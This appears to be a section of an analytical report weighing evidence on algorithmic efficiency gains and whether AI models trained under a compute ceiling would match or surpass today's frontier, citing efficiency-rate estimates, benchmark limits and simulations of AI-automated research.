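Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and scored between 45 and 50 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time. In September, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9, according to Scher's post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The DeepSeek model took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of what Grok 3 took. Yet according to the table, even a run of 10^25 FLOP should take years to match Grok 3.

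Grok 3 was probably an inefficient use of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, as a commenter on the post argued. DeepSeek may also have gained from distillation, longer reasoning and tuning for the tests. The table is therefore better for estimating when a capped run would match a well-executed, very large run than when it would match any particular product.

The multiplication can also mislead. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* points out that a better algorithm doesn't make the compute a developer has already used more effective. This doesn't affect the table if developers train each new model from scratch, using the latest methods and the whole compute allowance. A developer who kept extending an old model would gain less.

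All the rates come from years when compute was growing. Ho finds his guess of a tenfold gain a year hard to reconcile with the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain between two designs that don't look that different. Better data could account for much of the gain, and so could methods that help more at larger scales, whose advantage would stop growing under a compute ceiling.

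Saturated benchmarks can hide progress, and replacing them makes old forecasts hard to check. The same commenter predicted that by September 2026 some model would score 65 on the index with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall in a year in the compute needed for that score. Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder, so nobody can check the prediction against current scores. Time horizons have a similar problem because the tasks used to measure them are mostly short. Tadepalli counts 96 tasks in METR's set whose lengths come from timed attempts by people. Three quarters of them take less than 1.3 hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours, about a ninth of a month of work.

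There must also be a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and facts take up space in a model. If efficiency improved tenfold a year for a decade, a run of 10^23 FLOP would match a run of 10^33 FLOP using today's methods, which is a million times the largest run today. Nobody knows where the floor is, but gains would probably slow before reaching it, and sooner for factual knowledge than for reasoning.

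### Past the frontier or level below it

Small models have quickly caught up with large ones, which is the best evidence that capped models would soon reach today's frontier. Scher's median estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 16-fold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match one of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2.2 years. At his weighted average of nearly 60-fold a year, it would take 1.5 years. Critics suspected that these high rates were due to Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which were trained with unusually large amounts of compute. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell only to 44-fold.

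But to pass the frontier rather than just catch up with it, developers would need discoveries not already made with larger models. The strongest argument that they would find them is that AI could do the research. Tadepalli simulated research with a fixed number of people and chips, where better AI speeds up the search for better AI. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. In the central case, each doubling of total research effort made AI 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to sustain the acceleration.

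Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent isn't a probability. The simulations also leave out limits on training and experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume the opposite, that experiments are the only bottleneck, which rules out such an acceleration from the start. Much of the disagreement about capped models comes from these different assumptions.

Those who expect capped models to level off can cite Gundlach and colleagues. Tadepalli calculates that only about 2.6-fold of the gains the group could account for between 2012 and 2023 was independent of scale, or 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take 26 years, and it would be about 70 years before a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one of 4.6 × 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that in very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain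 they attribute to better hardware.

That is good evidence about model design, but it leaves out most of what has improved assistants since 2023. Ho thinks better data more likely explains the recent progress that came with little growth in training compute. If research is allowed, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would therefore probably let new models match today's frontier on most benchmarks within two to four years. The case for levelling off is much stronger at 10^23 FLOP, because the gap is 100 times larger and small models have gained least in factual knowledge.
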